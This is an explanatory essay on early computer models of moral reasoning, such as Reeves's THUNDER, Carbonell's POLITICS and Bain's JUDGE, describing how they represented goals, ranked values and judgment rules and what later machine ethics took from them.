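# Early computer models of moral reasoning and what machine ethics took from them

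## What the early models were and who built them

The early computer models of moral reasoning were programs that took a description of what someone had done or might do and produced a moral judgment about it, such as that a plan was wrong or that a driver was to blame for an injury. Researchers in artificial intelligence and cognitive science wrote them at a handful of North American universities between the late 1970s and the 1990s. Most of these researchers wanted to understand how people make moral judgments. Machine ethics, the field that tries to make machines take moral considerations into account in their own decisions or actions, mostly developed later.

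One of the programs, THUNDER, was given a story about two men on a hunting trip who catch a live rabbit and decide to have some fun by tying a stick of dynamite to it. THUNDER had to work out why that is wrong. People see why at once, so they easily overlook how much they have added to the text. A program has none of these additions unless somebody supplies them. Reeves, who wrote THUNDER at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), listed them in *Ethical Understanding* (1988). A reader has to infer that the men are going to blow the rabbit up, that watching will entertain them, and that they are exploiting the power they gained over it by capturing it. The reader also has to judge that blowing up a rabbit in order to watch is immoral.

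### The building blocks

The programmers built the early models mostly from symbols and rules. A symbol is a token that stands for something. In THUNDER, for example, P-Freedom stands for keeping one's liberty. The program can match such a token against others, rank it and attach it to a character in a story. A rule specifies what the program should conclude when certain conditions hold, for instance that a plan counts as bad if it deprives another person of something important.

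A goal is a state that a person or story character wants to reach or keep, such as the rabbit's goal of staying free. A plan is a stored sequence of actions that serves a goal. *Computing Value Judgements During Story Understanding* (Reeves, 1989) gives the example of robbing a bank to get the money for a car. Reeves also warned there that by the program's "beliefs" or "values" he meant data structures, and the same applies to every program described here.

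THUNDER stored larger stretches of knowledge in memory organization packets, or MOPs, a unit of memory proposed by the Yale computer scientist Roger Schank. A MOP groups what usually happens, and why, in one kind of situation. M-Blow-Up, for example, records that blowing a thing up destroys it, and that whoever does it has to light the fuse and get away. Nothing in M-Blow-Up explains why an explosion would be fun, so the program searched further and found a connection to M-Sado-Pleasures, which records that some people enjoy watching animals die. The rabbit story required seven MOPs, and THUNDER's dictionary had 300 entries. The program could read this story and a few other ironic ones that Reeves had prepared, but not stories in general.

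### The programs and their builders

Much of this machinery came from Yale. Robert Abelson, a psychologist there, published an account of the structure of belief systems in 1973, and in 1977 he and Schank published *Scripts, Plans, Goals and Understanding*, from which several later programs took their types of goal. Jaime Carbonell wrote his doctoral thesis at Yale on computer models of belief systems and built POLITICS. The program took a short report of an international conflict and a choice of ideology, then gave the answers a person with that ideology would give to questions about what ought to be done. *The Counterplanning Process* (Carbonell, 1979), published after he had moved to Carnegie Mellon University, includes a run in which the program, set to the views of a conservative American policy maker, advised against the Panama Canal treaty.

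William Bain finished JUDGE, a computer program, at Yale in 1986. Its input was the sequence of violent acts in a crime and their results, and its output was a prison sentence. In *A Case-Based Reasoning System for Subjective Assessment*, Bain called its method case-based reasoning, which solves a new problem by retrieving a similar old one and adjusting its solution for the differences. To set the sentence for one fatal stabbing, for example, JUDGE looked up an earlier one and compared the two fights act by act.

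At UCLA, Michael Dyer worked on programs that read stories in depth. His program BORIS, described in a 1983 book, worked out the goals and plans of a story's characters. Reeves thought such programs left out something basic, the reader's moral opinion of the characters, and he wrote THUNDER to supply it. THUNDER read short stories in English and answered questions about why a character was wrong and what lesson the story taught. Reeves published work on it in 1988 and 1989, then a dissertation, *Computational Morality*, in 1991.

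In 1983, the psychologist Thomas Shultz and M. Schleifer published a theory of how ordinary people reason about harm, which drew on jurisprudence and moral philosophy. Shultz then turned the theory into a program called Moral Reasoner at McGill University in Montreal. *A Rule Based Model of Judging Harm-doing* (Shultz, 1990) describes the program's input as a list of features of a case, such as whether the accused was careful and how foreseeable the harm was, and its output as a chain of conclusions ending in a finding on blame.

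The last group worked at the University of Pittsburgh, where Kevin Ashley had already modelled legal argument and Bruce McLaren joined him to try something similar in ethics. Their program TRUTH-TELLER took in two dilemmas about whether to tell the truth and produced about a page of English comparing the reasons in each. *Case-Based Comparative Evaluation in TRUTH-TELLER* (McLaren and Ashley, 1995) gives the example of a lawyer who is new to a kind of transaction and a coach whose star player is over age. McLaren's later program SIROCCO, from the end of the 1990s, took in a single dilemma and retrieved past cases and principles relevant to it.

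The programs differed in the input they used. POLITICS and THUNDER parsed English sentences, though only a few kinds. Moral Reasoner used tables of features that a programmer had made by hand for each case. TRUTH-TELLER also started from a hand-built network of actors, possible actions and reasons, and only its output was prose. Preparing the input by hand affects how much credit a program deserves, because a person who enters that a harm was foreseeable has already made part of the judgment. Shultz conceded that people probably differ in how they would encode a case, and that different encodings would lead to different conclusions.

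### A theory that has to run

Despite their differences, the builders mostly worked the same way. They wrote a psychological theory as a program, ran it, and treated any failure as a gap in the theory. This was ordinary practice in artificial intelligence at the time. The essay *Artificial Intelligence, Language, and the Study of Knowledge* describes the field's main methodology as "the use of computers to build precise models of cognitive theories".

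Shultz gave the clearest account of the benefits of modeling moral reasoning on a computer. A theory in prose can leave vague how causation, responsibility and blame fit together, but anyone writing a program has to specify which question comes first and what to do with the answer. When Shultz ran early versions of Moral Reasoner, he found inconsistencies and anomalies in the rules, corrected them, and tested the corrections in later runs. He thought these faults would have been extremely difficult to find without a working program.

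In Reeves's rabbit story, the men light the fuse and let the animal go. It runs under their truck for cover, and the explosion destroys the truck too. A program that tracks only whether plans succeed will identify a planning mistake, which is that the men should have broken the rabbit's legs first or taken it out to the middle of a field. Readers do not normally consider this. Reeves concluded that an account of how stories get their point must include the reader's moral judgment, and that no amount of extra knowledge about planning can replace it.

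The method has two weaknesses. A program that gives the right answers proves that its rules are enough to produce them, but people may reach the same answers another way. Shultz therefore claimed only that his model was "computationally sufficient" to match human reasoning qualitatively. A repair may also fit the program only to the case that exposed the fault, and only testing it on new cases can show whether this has happened.

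The best-known psychological theory of moral reasoning in those years was that of the American psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg. He put dilemmas to people and sorted the reasons they gave into stages, through which he held that a person's moral thinking develops. His theory describes the kind of reason that someone at a given stage will offer but, unlike a computer model, does not specify a procedure. For a story about two men, a rabbit and a stick of dynamite, it leaves open which facts to look up, in what order, and how to get from them to a verdict. Reeves cited Kohlberg and described his own work, alongside this research, as "the more mundane aspects of operationalizing moral reasoning". He suggested that somebody might later program several rival models of moral reasoning and compare how they behaved on stories.

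The programs do fall short of Kohlberg's work in one respect. He was trying to explain how moral thinking changes as people grow up, and none of them modelled that. Moral Reasoner even seems to conflict with his theory, since Shultz offered one set of rules for ordinary people from about the age of five upwards, whereas a stage theory would predict a different kind of reasoning in children. The two may not directly contradict each other, though, because Kohlberg's dilemmas are mostly about what someone ought to do, while Moral Reasoner deals with whom to blame once harm has happened.

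### Three aims

One might want these programs to model how people judge, to advise people or help them think, or to make a machine behave well. Writers on the subject can easily confuse these three aims. A program can do well at one and be useless or even harmful at another, because each has its own standard of success.

A program meant to model people is correct when it gives the answer those people would give, wise or foolish. POLITICS was such a program. Carbonell wrote that simulation was a means to "a better understanding of the mechanisms underlying human decision processes", and the program's verdict on the canal treaty counts as correct if a conservative of 1979 would have given it. POLITICS hardly dealt with morals. By Reeves's account, it rated a plan good if the plan served an important goal of the planner without damaging the planner's other important goals, and the plan's effects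 on anyone else were not part of the evaluation.

JUDGE had the same aim, but it is easier to misread as a proposal for the courts because it hands out prison sentences. Bain interviewed sitting judges in Connecticut, but he used sentencing to study how people keep their assessments consistent when they get little feedback on earlier ones, rather than to study legal reasoning as such. JUDGE therefore ignored guilty pleas, the gravity of the offender's record and the chance that he would offend again. These omissions would be indefensible in a tool for real judges, but they are debatable simplifications in a model of how one assessment leads to the next.

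Moral Reasoner also modelled people, but ordinary ones with no legal training. THUNDER modelled a reader, and its moral judgments served partly to guide its interpretation of the story. Once the program had found what was wrong in a story, it could narrow its search and interpret later events by how they bore on that wrong. Reeves regarded this narrowing as the benefit of the approach.

TRUTH-TELLER comes closest to the second aim. McLaren and Ashley thought that comparison with other cases may help someone decide what to do about a dilemma, and the program laid out arguments on both sides without choosing between them. They asked professional ethicists to grade its texts as they would grade short answers from undergraduates, which tested the quality of the reasoning but revealed little about whether ordinary people reason that way. SIROCCO, which provides relevant cases and principles, also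 served this aim, and McLaren later planned a computer tutor for ethics based on one of the two programs. The aims were not fully separate, though, because TRUTH-TELLER was also a first step towards a computational model of how ethicists compare cases.

None of these programs had the third aim. JUDGE's sentences were not imposed on anyone, and THUNDER could only print text. The survey *Computational Machine Ethics* (2025) defines its field as work that integrates ethical considerations into the decision-making of machines, which excludes the early models. McLaren's chapter *Computational Models of Ethical Reasoning* (2011) opens by asking how machines can support humans in ethical reasoning or, "even more significantly", replace them. The early work mostly bears on the first half of that question. Even there, an accurate model is not necessarily a good adviser, since a program could accurately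 reproduce the habits of a harsh judge. Such a program would be even less suitable as a replacement for human judgment.

### Who drew on whom

Among these programs, only the work that runs from Yale to UCLA looks like a tradition. Reeves's two papers cite Schank, Abelson, Dyer and Carbonell, and he presented THUNDER's way of recording a person's values as an extension of the one in POLITICS. The programs' reference lists do not support arranging all of them in a line, each improving on the last.

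Bain's paper has five references, two of them to his own work and none to Carbonell. His debt to Schank and Abelson shows only in the acknowledgements, where he thanks both for their comments. Reeves does not cite Bain in either of his own papers, although he presented THUNDER in 1988 at the same conference where Bain had presented JUDGE two years before.

Shultz mentions JUDGE but sets it aside, writing that judges may have a large stock of remembered cases to draw on but ordinary people do not. He does not cite Reeves, who had spoken about THUNDER at the same society's meeting the year before. Shultz and Bain share an outside source, the research of the psychologists Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie on how jurors decide.

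The Pittsburgh group, McLaren and Ashley, drew on medical ethicists who had recently revived casuistry, which is moral reasoning that compares a problem with clear model cases instead of deducing an answer from a theory. Their list of reasons for and against telling the truth goes back to the philosopher Sissela Bok's book on lying. They cite neither Bain nor Carbonell. Their work shared case-based reasoning with JUDGE, but that method also had roots in research on artificial intelligence and law, the field Ashley came from. Rissland, Ashley and Branting (2006) describe that research in *Case-based reasoning and law* as one of the main sources of case-based reasoning. The Pittsburgh work does have a slight link to THUNDER through the philosopher Stephen Toulmin. Reeves cites Toulmin's *The Place of Reason in Ethics* (1950), and Toulmin co-wrote one of the works on casuistry that McLaren and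 Ashley used.

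## Representing goals, plans and ranked values

Before a program can judge what someone did, it needs a description of the action that its rules can work on. A program can't use the sentence "She picked up the Michelin Guide" until its memory links restaurant guides to something the woman might want. Researchers at Yale worked on this step in the 1970s, writing programs that represented people's goals and their plans for achieving them. The work on representing values came from separate attempts to imitate people with strong political opinions.

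### From sentences to goals and plans

*In-Depth Understanding*, the thesis in which Dyer (1982) presented BORIS, describes earlier programs, including MARGIE, from 1975, which translated each sentence into a few primitive acts. In "John ate a hot dog", the verb called up INGEST, the act of taking any substance into the body. INGEST carried an expectation that something edible would follow, so the program interpreted "hot dog" as the food rather than a dog with a fever. But MARGIE also drew every inference it could from each sentence, and every inference led to others, so it had great difficulty with more than one sentence at a time.

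A later program, SAM, partly avoided this problem by using scripts, which list the usual events in a familiar setting. Given a story in which John went to a restaurant, ordered lobster and left a big tip, SAM could answer that he ate lobster, because in its restaurant script diners eat what they order. The script also included the waitress bringing the food, but not why she did so. SAM therefore could not follow a character who had a reason to depart from the routine.

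To follow such characters, a program has to represent goals. Somebody also has to supply them. As Carbonell (1982), in *Where Do Goals Come From?*, pointed out, the planning programs of the period did nothing until someone outside gave them a goal, and went back to idling once they had tried to reach it. Schank and Abelson's 1977 book sorted goals into types, of which five matter most here:

- Satisfaction goals come from bodily needs that keep returning, such as hunger, thirst and tiredness.
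- Enjoyment goals are things people do for pleasure, such as eating a gourmet dinner when they are not especially hungry.
- Achievement goals, or A-goals, are things people try to gain, such as money or a position.
- Preservation goals, or P-goals, are things people already have and want to keep, such as their health or freedom.
- Delta goals are steps on the way to some other goal, such as finding out where a restaurant is.

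Robert Wilensky's PAM (1978) explained characters' actions by working out their goals and plans. Dyer illustrates it with two sentences: "Willa was hungry. She picked up the Michelin Guide and got into her car." PAM had no script for reading a guidebook and driving to dinner, so it had to connect the sentences using general knowledge: eating satisfies hunger, going to a restaurant is one plan for eating, Michelin Guides give the locations of restaurants, and driving is one plan for getting somewhere.

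The first sentence gives Willa a satisfaction goal. A restaurant meal would meet it, but she then has two delta goals, knowing where a restaurant is and getting there. Picking up the guide serves the first, and getting into the car serves the second. PAM treated an action as explained once it had found a plan that included the action and fitted the character's goals.

This kind of explanation doesn't show whether an action is right or wrong. If Willa had stolen the guide from a shop, PAM's four facts would still connect it to her hunger, and none of them concerns the shopkeeper.

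### Proverbs as planning failures

Dyer wanted BORIS to understand a few complicated stories as deeply as possible. In one, Paul, whose wife Sarah wants a divorce, writes to his old friend Richard, a lawyer. At lunch, Richard spills coffee on Paul and drives him home to change, where Paul finds Sarah in the bedroom with another man. When asked why Richard then congratulated Paul, BORIS printed "PAUL WON THE DIVORCE CASE", although the story mentions only that Sarah's case was "shot". Dyer also ran the program on a second divorce story with a different plot and outcome, but he had to add some knowledge first.

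BORIS was also meant to find the point of a story. For this Dyer used thematic abstraction units, or TAUs, each of which stores a type of planning failure with the details removed. A TAU records the plan someone used, what it was supposed to achieve, why it failed, and how to avoid or recover from a failure of that type. People often express the same information as a proverb. TAU-POST-HOC, for example, corresponds to closing the barn door after the horse has escaped, and it has four parts:

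1. Someone wants to keep a thing, but a condition for keeping it is not met.
2. The person knows a plan that would meet the condition.
3. The person does not use the plan and loses the thing, then tries the plan as a way of getting it back. This fails, because the plan can prevent the loss but cannot reverse it.
4. In future, the person should use the plan while the thing is still there.

This pattern isn't specific to horses, so it fits stories on other subjects. In one of Dyer's examples, someone heard the proverb with the context "education" and was asked to recall an episode from his own life. He remembered a university chairman who offered him the research facilities he had long wanted, but only after another university had accepted him. Dyer concluded that people store memories partly by the kind of planning error involved. A single recollection is slim evidence for this, though Dyer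 also cites experiments by Colleen Seifert that he thought supported his approach.

In another of Dyer's stories, a farmer keeps refusing his hired hand a raise. When the man gets an offer from a neighbouring farm, the farmer offers him a good raise, but too late. The lesson of TAU-POST-HOC is that the farmer should have given the raise earlier. That advice is sound whether he had been paying a fair wage or cheating the man for years. A moral judgment would depend on which it was, but the TAU doesn't represent that information. The pattern also fits a burglar who puts on gloves after touching the safe, and his lesson is to put them on sooner.

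Hypocrisy is a harder case, because calling someone a hypocrite is normally a moral criticism. Dyer tells of a minister who, in an interview with *Penthouse*, attacked President Carter for giving an interview to *Playboy*. Readers summed this up as the pot calling the kettle black, or throwing stones when you live in a glass house. The first proverb is a reproach, but the second warns the person throwing stones about what may happen to his own house, so it is a much better fit for a structure organised around why plans fail.

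### A simulated ideologue

Abelson's work on ideology started from people's opinions rather than their plans. From the late 1950s, he and his students developed a program called the "ideology machine". In *EP 4.3*, Wardrip-Fruin (2008) describes the version that Abelson and Carroll published in 1965. It imitated a person they identified only as "a well-known right-winger". In 1973 Abelson confirmed that this was Barry Goldwater, the 1964 Republican presidential candidate.

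The program stored each belief as a concept, such as "Cuba", paired with a predicate, such as "subverts Latin America". Every concept and predicate had a number for how favourably the ideologue viewed it. The memory also recorded which items were instances of others. For example, Adlai Stevenson, who had twice run for president as a Democrat, counted as a liberal, and liberals counted as left-wingers.

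A user typed in a claim and its source, for instance that Stevenson claims Cuba threatens Latin America. If the claim was already stored in the program's memory, the program accepted it as credible, and if the opposite was stored, it did not. Otherwise it searched for support. To test whether liberals support anti-colonial policies, it checked each liberal in its memory for a belief of that kind, such as that Stevenson opposes Portugal on Angola. It found the claim credible if at least half of the liberals had one. If not, it could test the opposite claim or search among more general categories.

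The numbers determined how the program responded. When a trusted source reported that a good actor had done something good, the program expressed joy and stored the claim. When the evaluations clashed, it tried to deny the claim by finding support for the opposite, or to explain the claim away. Its three ways of explaining a claim away all reduced the actor's responsibility for the act. It could find someone who controlled the actor, treat the act as an accidental by-product of something the actor intended, or assume that the act would lead to a more fitting result. Abelson and Carroll illustrated the last of these with the claim that their own simulation had produced silly results, which the program could explain away by finding in its memory that silly results enrich understanding.

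Wardrip-Fruin also reports an attempt to check the credibility test against people. Under the program's rule, one example was enough to generalise about a class of actions, but generalising about a class of people required examples covering at least half its members. People generalised more readily about actions than about other people, as the rule predicted, but the difference was small.

This program had good and bad built into it, which PAM and Dyer's TAUs did not. But the programmers had already made the basic judgments when they chose the numbers. The program could defend the ideologue's dislike of an action against conflicting news, but the numbers didn't explain why the ideologue disliked it.

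### Goal trees in POLITICS

Carbonell, who wrote his thesis under Schank and Abelson, gave the ideologue reasons by describing him in terms of goals. His program POLITICS stored an ideology as a goal tree. Reeves (1989), in *Computing Value Judgments During Story Understanding*, defines this as a hierarchy of goals with two kinds of link. A subgoal link means that one goal is a means to another, and an importance link means that one goal outranks another. POLITICS also stored what a person with the ideology believed other countries wanted. Carbonell describes the two American ideologies as follows:

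| | US conservative | US liberal |
|---|---|---|
| Main American goal | Contain communism | Maintain world peace |
| Main Soviet goal | Dominate the world | Maintain world peace |
| Strong national defence | A means to containing communism | Less important than humanitarian goals |

The Panama Canal run started from one sentence stating that Congress was expected to approve the treaty. POLITICS matched this to a script for parliamentary procedure and inferred a vote in favour. It used the main terms of the treaty, which it had in memory, to infer that control of the canal would pass from the United States to Panama. The ideology made no difference up to this point.

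The program then compared the transfer with the goals in the conservative's tree. It found that the transfer would harm two American goals, military strength and the ability to deter Soviet aggression, and would activate a Soviet goal, control of Panama. In response to questions, it answered that the Panamanian leader Torrijos was a communist, that he would let Russia control Panama, and that the United States might be unable to stop it. When asked why Americans should worry about this, POLITICS printed "BECAUSE RUSSIA WANTS TO CONTROL THE WORLD". It went on to recommend a vote against the treaty.

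One can work out the liberal reading by hand from Carbonell's description. The United States still gives up the canal and loses military strength, but the loss counts for less because defence ranks below humanitarian goals. The different Soviet goal matters more, because if the Soviet Union mainly wants peace, the transfer gives it no reason to seize the canal, and the story about a communist takeover does not begin. To favour the treaty, POLITICS would still need a further belief, for instance that the treaty would improve relations with Panama or help the people living there.

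Much of the disagreement between the two ideologies is therefore about what the Soviet Union is trying to do, which is a question of fact. A program that stores such beliefs as part of an ideology cannot easily separate a difference over values from a difference over facts. Carbonell did not need to separate them, because he wanted to model different ideologies with the same reasoning process, and changing the goals was enough for that.

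The reasoning process consisted mainly of what Carbonell called counterplanning strategies, which are rules for blocking an opponent or for achieving a goal despite opposition. He thought that about forty of them were enough for most conflicts. One rule is to threaten something the opponent values more than the goal in dispute, which the planner finds by searching the opponent's goal tree. Carbonell used this rule to explain the Arab oil embargo that followed American support for Israel in the 1973 war. The embargo threatened a goal that the United States ranked above helping Israel.

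Carbonell also used goal trees to represent personality, treating each trait as a change to a standard tree of an ordinary person's goals. An ambitious person, for instance, would have power and status higher in the tree. A detailed goal tree also helps to predict what someone will do. In one of his examples, Jesse James and Bill Morgan join forces to rob a payroll train, and we would normally expect them to split the money. But a program with a detailed tree for James could predict treachery, and in Carbonell's continuation James shoots Morgan and takes everything.

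### What a goal tree leaves out

What James did fits a category in POLITICS that Carbonell called "false cooperation", in which someone works with a rival until they reach a shared goal and then turns on him. Several of the strategies have deceptive versions like this. In another example, John and Bill are competing for Mary's attention at a party. John telephones the host to report that Bill's house is on fire, and Bill rushes home. Carbonell describes the fact that there was no fire as "relevant only to the likelihood of success", since Bill might ring his neighbours and find out.

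This is the indifference to other people that Reeves objected to in POLITICS. Carbonell's definition of success has the same limit. He compared the initial value I, the desired value D and the resulting value R of whatever the goal concerns.

| | Failure | Partial success | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achievement goal | I = R < D | I < R < D | I < R = D |
| Preservation goal | R < I = D | R slightly below I = D | R = I = D |

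He applied this to Somalia's invasion of the Ogaden, a region of Ethiopia. Somalia has an achievement goal because it starts with no control of the region and wants full control. Ethiopia has a preservation goal because it starts with full control and wants to keep it. If the Ethiopian army stops the invasion but gives up a strip of border and several villages, both countries have a partial success. The calculation leaves out the people in those villages, and it has no bearing on whether Somalia should have invaded.

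A goal tree can include concern for other people. The liberal tree in POLITICS had humanitarian goals, and Carbonell's 1982 paper listed living by a society's morals among the goals that the society teaches or imposes. A plan that hurts someone would conflict with the planner's own goals if the planner had such a goal and ranked it high enough. But if John does not care about honesty, his lie about the fire is a good plan by his own tree, even though a moral judge ought to object to it.

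Reeves also complained that a goal tree mixes up what someone thinks is good with what they think are good ways of getting it. THUNDER therefore kept a ranked list of values separate from the strategies for pursuing them. Reeves admitted that this gave up the convenience of a single structure.

### Ranked values in argumentation

The computer scientist Trevor Bench-Capon and others later used ranked values in value-based argumentation, an approach to reasoning about what to do. An argument for an action is based on a value that the action would promote, and other arguments may attack it. Each audience has its own ranking of the values, and an attack succeeds unless the audience ranks the attacked argument's value above the attacking argument's value. Two audiences can therefore consider the same arguments and reach different conclusions.

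*Ethical Approaches and Autonomous Systems* (Bench-Capon, 2019) uses a small model based on Aesop's fable of the ant and the grasshopper. In summer each agent either works, which builds up food but reduces pleasure, or plays. In winter an agent that played has no food and has to ask a worker for some. The worker can give away its surplus or feast on it, and without help the other agent dies. Bench-Capon labels each action with the values it promotes or demotes, here life and pleasure.

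Suppose the ant has worked while the grasshopper played, and the grasshopper now asks for food. One argument is that the ant should give because this promotes life, and another is that it should feast because this promotes pleasure. The argument for giving wins if the audience ranks life above pleasure, but the ant may feast if the audience has the opposite ranking.

As in POLITICS, the reasoning stays the same while the ranking changes. But Bench-Capon's labels also record whose life or pleasure is at stake, so the model includes the effect on the grasshopper whether or not the ant cares about it. This partly answers Reeves's objection. The purpose of the rankings also differs, because POLITICS used them to imitate a particular kind of person, while Bench-Capon is discussing machines that should behave ethically. He makes the designers of those machines responsible for the ethics.

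Reeves acknowledged his debt to POLITICS, but the case that it influenced Bench-Capon is much weaker. Bench-Capon traces his method to earlier work on practical reasoning with values and relates it to virtue ethics, which judges actions by the virtues or vices they exemplify. Ranked values may well have developed independently in POLITICS and in his work.

Bench-Capon also accepts that a ranking of values is subjective. He mentions Achilles, who chose glory and an early death over a long life in obscurity, and nobody thought worse of him for it. This makes it hard for a designer to show that the grasshopper was wrong to play all summer, since the grasshopper may simply rank pleasure above life. Bench-Capon therefore turns to something more basic than values, the psychologist Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of human needs, in which people should satisfy lower needs before higher ones. Food belongs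 to the lowest of the five levels, and Bench-Capon places solitary play at the highest or next to it. This gives him an argument for working that does not depend on how anyone ranks values.

The same hierarchy seems to settle what the ant should do in winter. The grasshopper's need for food is more basic than the need for company that a communal feast satisfies, so the ant should give it food. Bench-Capon does not think this is enough, because the grasshopper is hungry through its own choice, and feeding it would condone that choice and leave the ant worse off. How the grasshopper came to be hungry is a fact about the past, and neither a ranking of values nor a hierarchy of needs takes it into account.

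## Judging whether a plan is wrong

Carbonell's POLITICS could work out whether a plan served the planner, and Dyer's BORIS could find the mistake that made a plan fail. THUNDER also judged whether the plan was morally wrong. To separate these tasks, Reeves compared two plans. In the first, a man called John decides to save money by never changing the oil in his new car. In the second, he decides to rob a bank to buy a new car.

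### Two questions about a plan

Both plans are bad, but for different reasons. Skipping oil changes will cost John more than it saves, since he will eventually have to replace the engine. Robbing the bank might work, but it takes other people's money. Reeves distinguished pragmatic reasons, which concern a plan's consequences for the planner and bear on whether it will work, from ethical reasons, which concern its consequences for anyone else and bear on whether it is right. When asked why John was wrong to rob the bank, THUNDER produced the answer "John is taking money from the bank depositors".

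The program stored each belief as a record of who held it, what it was about and how strong it was. The holder could be a character in the story or THUNDER itself, which stood in for the reader. A factual belief was true or false, with some degree of certainty. An evaluative belief was positive or negative, and most were about plans. A negative belief about a plan meant that the plan should not be used. THUNDER evaluated an action only as part of a plan, so it could not judge whether tying something to a rabbit was wrong until it had inferred what the men were trying to do.

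Reeves connected this design to noncognitivism, the philosophical view that moral statements are neither true nor false and that nobody can ultimately prove them. Among noncognitivists, A. J. Ayer thought moral statements express emotions, Charles Stevenson thought they influence other people's attitudes, and R. M. Hare thought they guide conduct rationally. Reeves took noncognitivism to mean that THUNDER only had to give reasons for its judgments, based on somebody's values, and did not have to establish that they were true.

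His example is a high school student who kills himself after flunking out. A Catholic who believes suicide is a mortal sin will think the student's plan was wrong, but a samurai who prefers death to disgrace will not. The program should likewise reach different verdicts when given different values, and nothing in it could show that any of them was mistaken.

THUNDER did not need noncognitivism, though, because someone who thinks moral claims can be true may still store beliefs about what is good separately from beliefs about engines. The separation is a design choice, and language models may not have anything like it. Wang (2025), in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, reports that a range of models compute diverse evaluative judgments along one dominant dimension. This "Valence-Assent Axis" combines how good something is with whether to accept a claim.

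### The ranking of values

THUNDER's idea of what is good came from the ranked list of values in its ideology. Reeves based the values on the psychologist Milton Rokeach's work on the ends that people pursue in life, and wrote them as goals of the types that Schank and Abelson had defined. The list runs from the most to the least important group:

1. Preservation values are health, freedom, possessions, self-esteem and social esteem.
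2. Interpersonal values are love and friendship.
3. Personal values are intellect, tranquility and salvation.
4. Acquirement values are respect, status, power and possessions.
5. Entertainment values are excitement and enjoyment.

Possessions appear twice because keeping what one owns is a different goal from getting more. In the bank robbery, the depositors want to keep their money and John wants to get a car. Preservation values outrank all the others, so the depositors' goal is more important than his.

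Each preservation value also came with an ordered list of the people it covered. THUNDER itself was first, followed by its family, its friends, its social group, its nation and everyone else. A programmer could reorder the values or the people to represent a different reader. A patriot might put the nation's freedom above the other preservation values, and a religious person might move salvation up the list. Reeves also mentions a white supremacist, who values freedom only for white people.

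Money is not on the list because people want it for the sake of something else. If THUNDER read only that John had robbed a bank, it inferred that he wanted money, then searched for what he would use it for, such as possessions or parties, until it reached a value. Without this step, it could not have compared John's purpose with the harm he caused.

The other part of the ideology, the planning strategies, recorded how a person thought people should pursue each value. Two people may both want to keep their money, but one avoids spending it while the other puts it into treasury bonds to avoid risk. A strategy could also affect choices about other values. Someone who believes in protecting health through prevention will consider regular doctor's visits a good plan, but will not consider skydiving a good plan for entertainment.

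### The judgment rules

THUNDER used eight rules to judge a plan from facts about it. Reeves described the rules as universal, meaning that readers with different ideologies would use the same rules but apply them to different beliefs and values.

| Rule | What the plan does | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| P-1 | Achieves the value it was meant to achieve | Good |
| P-2 | Damages one of the planner's own values | Bad |
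| P-3 | Does better than a competing plan on some measure, such as cost or risk | Good |
| P-4 | Does worse than a competing plan on such a measure | Bad |
| E-1 | Achieves a value for someone else | Good |
| E-2 | Damages a value of someone else | Bad |
| E-3 | Achieves a value while intentionally damaging a less important one | Good |
| E-4 | Achieves a value while intentionally damaging a more important one | Bad |

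The bank robbery shows how the rules work together. John would get the money for his car, which is a reason in favour under P-1. Robbing a bank is also faster than earning the money and more effective than mugging someone, so there are two more reasons in favour under P-3. But John might be caught and imprisoned, which counts against the plan under P-4. The depositors would also lose their money, and the robbery would threaten the lives of the bank's employees. These are two objections under E-2.

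The story does not mention any employees. THUNDER inferred the danger to them from its stored plan for robbing a bank. That plan included a smaller one for threatening people, which recorded a danger to the health of whoever was threatened.

The program now had three reasons in favour and three against, and it kept all six. Reeves did not consider this a contradiction, since a person can see reasons on both sides. THUNDER reached a verdict by giving ethical reasons precedence over pragmatic ones. It judged the robbery wrong because there was an ethical objection to it, and further evidence that robbing banks was quick or profitable would not have changed the verdict.

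The rules can give a reason why a plan is wrong without showing how serious the wrong is. Reeves listed three factors for judging seriousness: how important the damaged goal was to the person who had it, how long the damage would last, and how many people the plan affected. Reeves measured how long damage would last by how hard it was to recover. Stolen property, unlike a life, can be replaced at some expense. As for the number of people affected, John harms more people by dumping toxic waste in a swimming hole, which affects everyone who wants to swim there, than by punching Jerry.

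### Whose values decide

Reeves's next example is John, who takes steroids to improve his physique. Suppose he wants to feel better about himself, and both he and the reader know about the side effects. The plan helps his self-esteem and damages his health. It affects nobody else, so by Reeves's definition the reasons should all be pragmatic. But rule E-4 makes the plan unethical, because THUNDER ranks health above self-esteem.

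Reeves called E-3 and E-4 ethical rules because the importance of each value comes from the understander's ranking, in this case THUNDER's. John may have thought about the risk and accepted it, but the program still judges that he should care more about his health. If a programmer ranked self-esteem above health and left the facts about steroids unchanged, E-3 would apply instead and THUNDER would have an ethical reason to approve.

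This seems too strict. Many readers would call John foolish rather than immoral, and some would say that his body is his own business. THUNDER could have treated the disagreement as pragmatic by recording that it would choose differently. With E-4, it treats a difference in priorities as morally wrong even when only the planner suffers.

The rule also misrepresents the Catholic's objection to suicide. THUNDER could condemn the student's plan by ranking his health above what other people think of him. The Catholic's reason is that suicide is a mortal sin, which is not a claim about how much health is worth. The verdict would be the same, but Reeves wanted the program to model the reader's reasons too.

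### Obligations and character

Ranked values don't explain why John should repay five dollars that he borrowed from Bill. He may not want to, and Bill may hardly miss the money. Reeves therefore gave THUNDER obligations, which are beliefs that someone should have a goal, whether or not they have it. The program inferred from its knowledge of borrowing that John should have the goal of paying Bill back. If it then read that John never intended to repay him, it judged this ethically wrong.

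Obligations also came from relationships and social roles. In the program's record of teachers and students, teachers should want their students to learn, and students should want to show that they have learned. Cheating on a test is therefore wrong partly because it violates the student's obligation to the teacher. These obligations let THUNDER take some account of the past, since a loan or a promise changes what someone ought to do next. But Reeves had to attach the obligations to each relationship, and the judgment rules provided no way to challenge them.

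THUNDER also generated and stored character assessments. Reeves described three kinds in *Ethical Understanding*. A character who risked something to help another got a virtuous assessment, one who suffered through no fault of their own got a sympathetic assessment, and one who caused harm got a negative assessment. The negative assessment was stronger if the harm was large and the purpose trivial, as when someone spends the rent money on lottery tickets. It was weaker if someone stole food to feed starving children.

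THUNDER could assess a character from his behaviour or from a description. If John beat up Jerry and took his lunch money, the program assessed John negatively. If the story called John a mean, spiteful sixth grader, the program predicted that he would do such things. The entry for "coward" was more specific than a low rating of character, recording that the person gives up a goal when faced with adversity and loses self-esteem as a result.

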